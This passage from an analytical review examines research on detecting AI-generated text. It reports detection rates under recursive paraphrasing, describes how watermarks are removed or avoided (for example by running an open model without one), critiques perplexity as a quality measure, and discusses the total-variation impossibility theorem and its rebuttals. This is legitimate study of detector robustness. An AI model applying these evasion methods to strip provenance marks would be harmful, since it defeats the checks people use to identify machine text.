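The fourth version, from January 2025, adds a test with a more modern target model, Llama-2-13B, and uses the smaller Llama-2-7B to paraphrase, again on XSum news text. One of the detectors looks for a newer watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which uses a secret sequence of random numbers, rather than a green list, to guide the choice of tokens. The detector checks how well a text lines up with that sequence, even if someone has inserted or deleted words. Averaged over the possible secret sequences, the watermark doesn't change how likely the model is to produce any given text, so its designers call it "distortion-free".

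These are the detection rates at 1% false positives:

| Detector | Before | One round | Two rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi watermark | 98.8% | 53.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% |
| Average log probability | 99.2% | 65.2% | 53.6% | 47.6% |
| Logarithm of token rank | 98.0% | 56.4% | 44.4% | 38.8% |
| Longformer classifier | 77.2% | 47.6% | 45.4% | 43.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | 67.2% | 40.4% | 31.6% | 30.4% |
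| RoBERTa-large | 64.8% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 52.4% |
| DetectGPT, best variant | 61.2% | 20.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| MAGE classifier | 45.7% | 40.5% | 40.0% | 42.1% |

One round of paraphrasing cut the newer watermark's detection rate by almost half. After five rounds it detected fewer texts than six of the other seven detectors, although it had started level with the best of them. Its detection rate fell 63 percentage points in the first two rounds and only 9 in the last three. Most other detectors' rates also fell mostly in the early rounds, which suggests that each further round with this paraphraser had less effect.

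The simple log-probability threshold did surprisingly well. In the earlier tests, it had caught only 11% of GPT-2 passages even without paraphrasing, but it caught 99% of Llama-2-13B passages before paraphrasing and nearly half after five rounds. Llama-2 text and rewordings by a smaller Llama-2 model are probably both more predictable than GPT-2 text. The T5 paraphraser made texts less predictable, so a different paraphraser might have lowered the threshold's detection rate much further.

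MAGE is a classifier trained on text from many models and sources. Rewording barely affected its score, but it had missed more than half the texts before any rewording, so the steady score is weak evidence of robustness. Sadasivan and colleagues caution that the training data for such classifiers included XSum, which may have helped them in this test.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, also removed watermarks with only minor loss of text quality. They attacked three schemes: the original soft watermark, the one by Kuditipudi and colleagues, and one by Zhao and colleagues. They expect their attack to become easier as models improve. Unlike paraphrasing, it aims to preserve the quality of the text but not its meaning, as the Maryland group point out, so the content may change. That may not matter to a spammer, but it would to a student who needs the essay to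 make a particular argument.

Even if a watermark survived every paraphraser, people could avoid it by using a model without one. Krishna and colleagues note that people who run an open model themselves can leave the watermark out, because the program adds it during generation and it is not part of the model's weights. The Maryland group argues that an attacker might still choose to paraphrase because the watermarked model may be more capable or better suited to the task, and a weaker model may be good enough to reword its output. The attack is most useful when the best models have watermarks and decent paraphrasers do not.

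## 2024 and 2025: measuring text quality and narrowing the claims

To be useful, a paraphrasing attack must evade the detector and produce text that reads well and keeps its original meaning. Detection rates measure only the evasion. The first two versions of *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* assessed the quality of the reworded text mainly by perplexity, which measures only how predictable a text is.

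### What perplexity misses

Suppose a 300-token passage has a perplexity of 5.2, and a paraphraser replaces one word with another to which the scoring model assigns a tenth of the probability. The average log probability falls by ln(10)/300, or about 0.008, and perplexity rises to 5.24. The rise is the same whether the new word is a harmless synonym or reverses the passage's main claim. A false statement can even lower perplexity if people write it more often than the true one.

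Repetition greatly lowers perplexity. If a 20-token sentence with a perplexity of 20 appears ten times in a row, and the model gives each token in the nine repeats a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a perplexity of about 1.5. Lower perplexity counts as better quality, so this text would score better than any passage in the paper's tests.

A rise in perplexity is also hard to interpret. Kirchenbauer et al. point out that standard training rewards a language model for output that is more predictable than typical human text. A paraphrase with higher perplexity may therefore be closer to human writing rather than lower in quality.

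In their own study of watermarks, they measured repetition and meaning separately. For repetition, they took the share of unique n-grams (sequences of n tokens) at each length, multiplied these shares together, and calculated −log(1 − product). A text in which 60% of single tokens, 95% of pairs and 99% of triples are unique scores about 0.83. A sentence repeated ten times has only about 10% unique n-grams at each length and scores 0.001. For meaning, they used P-SP, a model that scores how similar two texts are.

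### The human ratings

The third version, from February 2024, adds a human study. For each of two paraphrasers, DIPPER and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the researchers put 20 watermarked passages through five rounds of paraphrasing. Three crowd workers gave each paraphrase two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how well it preserved the content and one for grammar and general quality. This should give 300 ratings of each kind per paraphraser.

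The table sets these ratings beside two automatic measures, perplexity and the accuracy of a model answering questions about a passage:

| Measure | DIPPER | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Content ratings of 4 or 5 | 70.4% | 83% |
| Grammar ratings of 4 or 5 | 89% | 88% |
| Perplexity after rewording (5.2 before) | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| Question-answering accuracy after rewording (97% before) | 95.5% | 97% |

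Workers thought LLaMA-2 preserved the content better, but its paraphrases had the higher perplexity. Someone choosing a paraphraser by perplexity alone would have picked the one that lost more of the meaning. (The paper's text gives the starting perplexity as 5.5 instead of 5.2, which makes no difference to this comparison.)

Both paraphrasers got better ratings for grammar than for content, and the gap was much wider for DIPPER. Its output usually read well even when it no longer matched the original. Workers gave DIPPER's content a 5 in 35.1% of ratings and noticed at least some change in the rest. By the fifth round, 17.5% of ratings indicated that most of the information was lost.

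That last figure is probably 10 ratings out of 57. The published percentages for DIPPER are consistent with 55 to 57 ratings per round, not the expected 60, so a few seem to be missing. Even if every rating were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The actual margin is wider because each round's ratings cover only 20 passages, with three workers rating each paraphrase. The ratings are enough to show that repeated paraphrasing with DIPPER sometimes destroys the content, but not to measure exactly how often.

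A student with one essay can read the paraphrase and fix any mistakes or go back to an earlier round of paraphrasing, but a spammer with thousands of product reviews is unlikely to do this.

LLaMA-2's ratings are also evidence that evading detection does not always require losing meaning. In the test on OPT-13B text, one round of LLaMA-2 lowered the watermark's detection rate further than one round of DIPPER. Better paraphrasers may evade detection more easily while preserving more of the content.

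### The question-answering test

The group also tried to measure automatically how well paraphrasing preserved meaning. They used 200 items from SQuAD-v2, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each question refers to a passage from Wikipedia. If a model can still answer the questions after the passages are paraphrased, the paraphraser has presumably kept the relevant facts. Accuracy fell from 97% to 95.5%, a difference of three questions, when DIPPER paraphrased the passages, and didn't change when LLaMA-2 did.

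However, the prompt in the paper's Appendix B.2 shows the model the correct answer, so the model could have given that answer even if the paraphraser had removed it from the passage. Running the same prompt without the passage would show how often this happens. Without this control, the small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the paraphrases preserved the original meaning.

A stricter version of the test would still check only the facts that someone had thought to ask about. In one sample paraphrase in Appendix B.3, for example, a person who had their appendix removed in the original has had a *cancer* removed instead. This would be a serious error in a news story about a real person, but the new sentence is fluent, and one changed word hardly affects perplexity. A model could also still correctly answer a question about who had the operation or when.

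### Evasion and quality on the same texts

The human ratings cover only the watermark experiment. Nobody rated the T5 paraphrases that the group used against DetectGPT and the RoBERTa classifiers, so the only check on their quality is perplexity. The question-answering test used passages from SQuAD rather than the texts from the detection tests.

The paper also doesn't seem to report, for any set of texts, how many both evaded detection and kept their meaning. The two separate percentages don't determine that number. If 50 of 100 paraphrases evade a detector and 70 keep their meaning, the number that do both could be as low as 20, if every paraphrase that loses its meaning evades detection, or as high as 50, if every paraphrase that evades detection keeps its meaning. There is some reason to expect the lower number, because a paraphraser that changes more of the wording removes more of the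 watermark but also has more chances to introduce errors.

After five rounds of DIPPER, about 90% of passages evaded the watermark detector in the main test, and 17.5% of the ratings reported that most of the information was lost. If the rated passages are typical, at least about four-fifths of the evading passages avoided that level of damage, even if every badly damaged passage evaded detection. The attack therefore can't have worked only by destroying the content. But this calculation doesn't account for smaller errors, such as the change from an appendix to a cancer, which can matter just as much.

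Kirchenbauer et al. come closer to measuring text quality and detection together. They asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages to remove the watermark, and offered prizes to those who did it best while staying faithful to the text. They plotted each writer's P-SP similarity score against the watermark's z-score. All the writers had similarity scores far above 0.7, the level expected of an expert paraphrase. A similar plot for each round of DIPPER would show how much meaning the text loses with each further drop in detection. P-SP would not catch every factual error, so human raters would still need to check at least a sample.

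### From "impossibility" to "stress test"

The group also changed how it described its results. In the 2023 abstract, it wrote that detectors were "not reliable in practical scenarios" and presented its theorem as an "impossibility result". In the third version, from 2024, it wrote of the "hardness" of detection instead. By 2025 it was presenting the experiments as a stress test of detectors "in the presence of an attacker", and the longer title of the journal version includes the same idea.

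The 2025 wording fits the experiments better because nearly all of them involve someone deliberately disguising a text, which many people who use AI never try to do. A detector that fails against five rounds of paraphrasing may still be useful for estimating how much undisguised AI text appears on a website. Several of the detectors performed poorly even before any paraphrasing, so they may be poor at this too, but that problem is separate from their vulnerability to paraphrasing.

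*Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* also makes a more cautious claim about quality in its final abstract, which says that recursive paraphrasing only slightly degrades text quality "in many cases". That is fair for grammar and for most of LLaMA-2's output, but it understates the degradation in DIPPER's fifth round, and most of the recursive tests used DIPPER.

### The theorem

The mathematical result behind the word "impossibility" stayed in the paper. It gives an upper limit on how well any detector can perform, based on how much human and AI writing differ. That difference is measured by the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if the distributions of human and AI text are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common.

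The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate can't exceed TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Plotting the highest possible detection rate at each false positive rate and taking the area under the curve gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The first inequality also limits the detection rate at 1% false positives:

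| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 91% |

If AI text became almost indistinguishable from human text, TV would approach 0 and even the best detector would do little better than guessing. But the theorem doesn't show that this has happened or will happen. It contains no estimate of TV for any model, and TV depends on the choice of human and AI texts. A high TV doesn't guarantee a good detector either, because the theorem sets only an upper limit on detector performance.

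### More text as a way around the limit

Within weeks, another group in the same university department raised the first objection. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the inequality but argue that a detector can often use more than one text. For example, someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts.

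As an invented example, suppose that some feature, such as a certain sentence pattern, appears in 50% of people's posts and 60% of a bot's. An observer could learn almost nothing from one post. With 100 independent posts, though, a person's account would have about 50 with the feature and a bot's about 60. A detector that counts them would catch a little over a third of the bots at a 1% false positive rate. With 400 posts, the expected counts are 200 and 240, and the detector would catch about 95%.

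Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a detector classifies a collection of posts together, the relevant total variation (TV) distance is between human and AI collections, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent posts grows. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so halving that distance requires about four times as many posts. Detection fails completely only if the human and AI distributions are identical.

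This undermines the conclusion that a small total variation distance for one text makes detection impossible in practice. It doesn't contradict the original theorem, which applies equally to single posts and to collections.

In the second version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues replied that the argument assumes samples are independent, which is often untrue of real text. A hundred posts from the same template may contain hardly more evidence than one. The sentences of an essay share a subject and a writer, so they can't count as separate samples the way the posts in the example do. By October 2023, Chakraborty and colleagues had extended their result to samples that are not independent. This removes the independence assumption, but closely related samples generally add less evidence, so a detector would need more of them.

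*Position* (Chakraborty et al., 2024), the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, also tests RoBERTa classifiers and the commercial detector GPTZero on increasing amounts of text.

Whether a detector can get enough text depends on the setting. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that covers the dispute, points out that an investigator can prompt a suspected chatbot as often as they like, while a teacher may have only one student essay. In the worst case, the class's own writing may also closely resemble a model's. The survey leaves open how to improve detection when no further samples are available.

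### Whether similarity is the real obstacle

Kirchenbauer et al. question whether the theorem describes the main problem. The theorem matters most if a language model writes like a randomly chosen person, but they argue that standard training doesn't produce such a model and that most customers wouldn't want one. A company is more likely to sell a model that writes clear, polished prose, which differs from the full range of human writing.

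They also argue that a watermark could work even if a model imitated people perfectly. There are usually many good ways to continue a text. Different mathematicians, for example, can write different correct proofs of the same theorem while following the same logical steps. A watermark can use a rule to favour some of these options without making the text worse, and the detector has access to that rule. Kirchenbauer et al. reply that nobody has demonstrated the ideal paraphraser in the Maryland group's argument, which picks at random from all possible wordings. When GPT-3.5 reworded watermarked text from the weaker LLaMA-7B in their tests, the watermark detector still had an AUROC above 85% at 200 tokens and above 90% at 600. GPT-3.5 also tended to summarise longer passages, sometimes cutting them by more than half, so part of its success at evading detection came from leaving things out.

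Their broadest objection is that detectors fail because nobody knows how to describe the differences between human and AI text, not because the differences are small. Their example is a model with a fixed random seed, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt. People would write a wide range of answers, so the total variation distance between the model's output and human text is close to 1. But a detector can't use this difference unless it knows which answer the model gives.

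The Maryland paper's results support this objection in at least one case. A detector's detection rate minus its false positive rate can't exceed TV, so any detector that works sets a minimum for TV. After T5 reworded the GPT-2 news passages once, RoBERTa-large still caught 92.5% of them at 1% false positives, which puts TV at roughly 0.9 or more for those texts. DetectGPT caught only 8.4% of them. The reworded text was still very different from human writing, but DetectGPT failed because it tested for the wrong difference.

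The results for five rounds of rewording are less clear. In the test with Llama-2-13B, the best detector's 52.4% detection rate implies a TV of at least about 0.5. For the watermarked OPT passages, the 9.7% detection rate implies only that TV is above roughly 0.09. The true TV could be much larger, since the watermark detector counts only green tokens.
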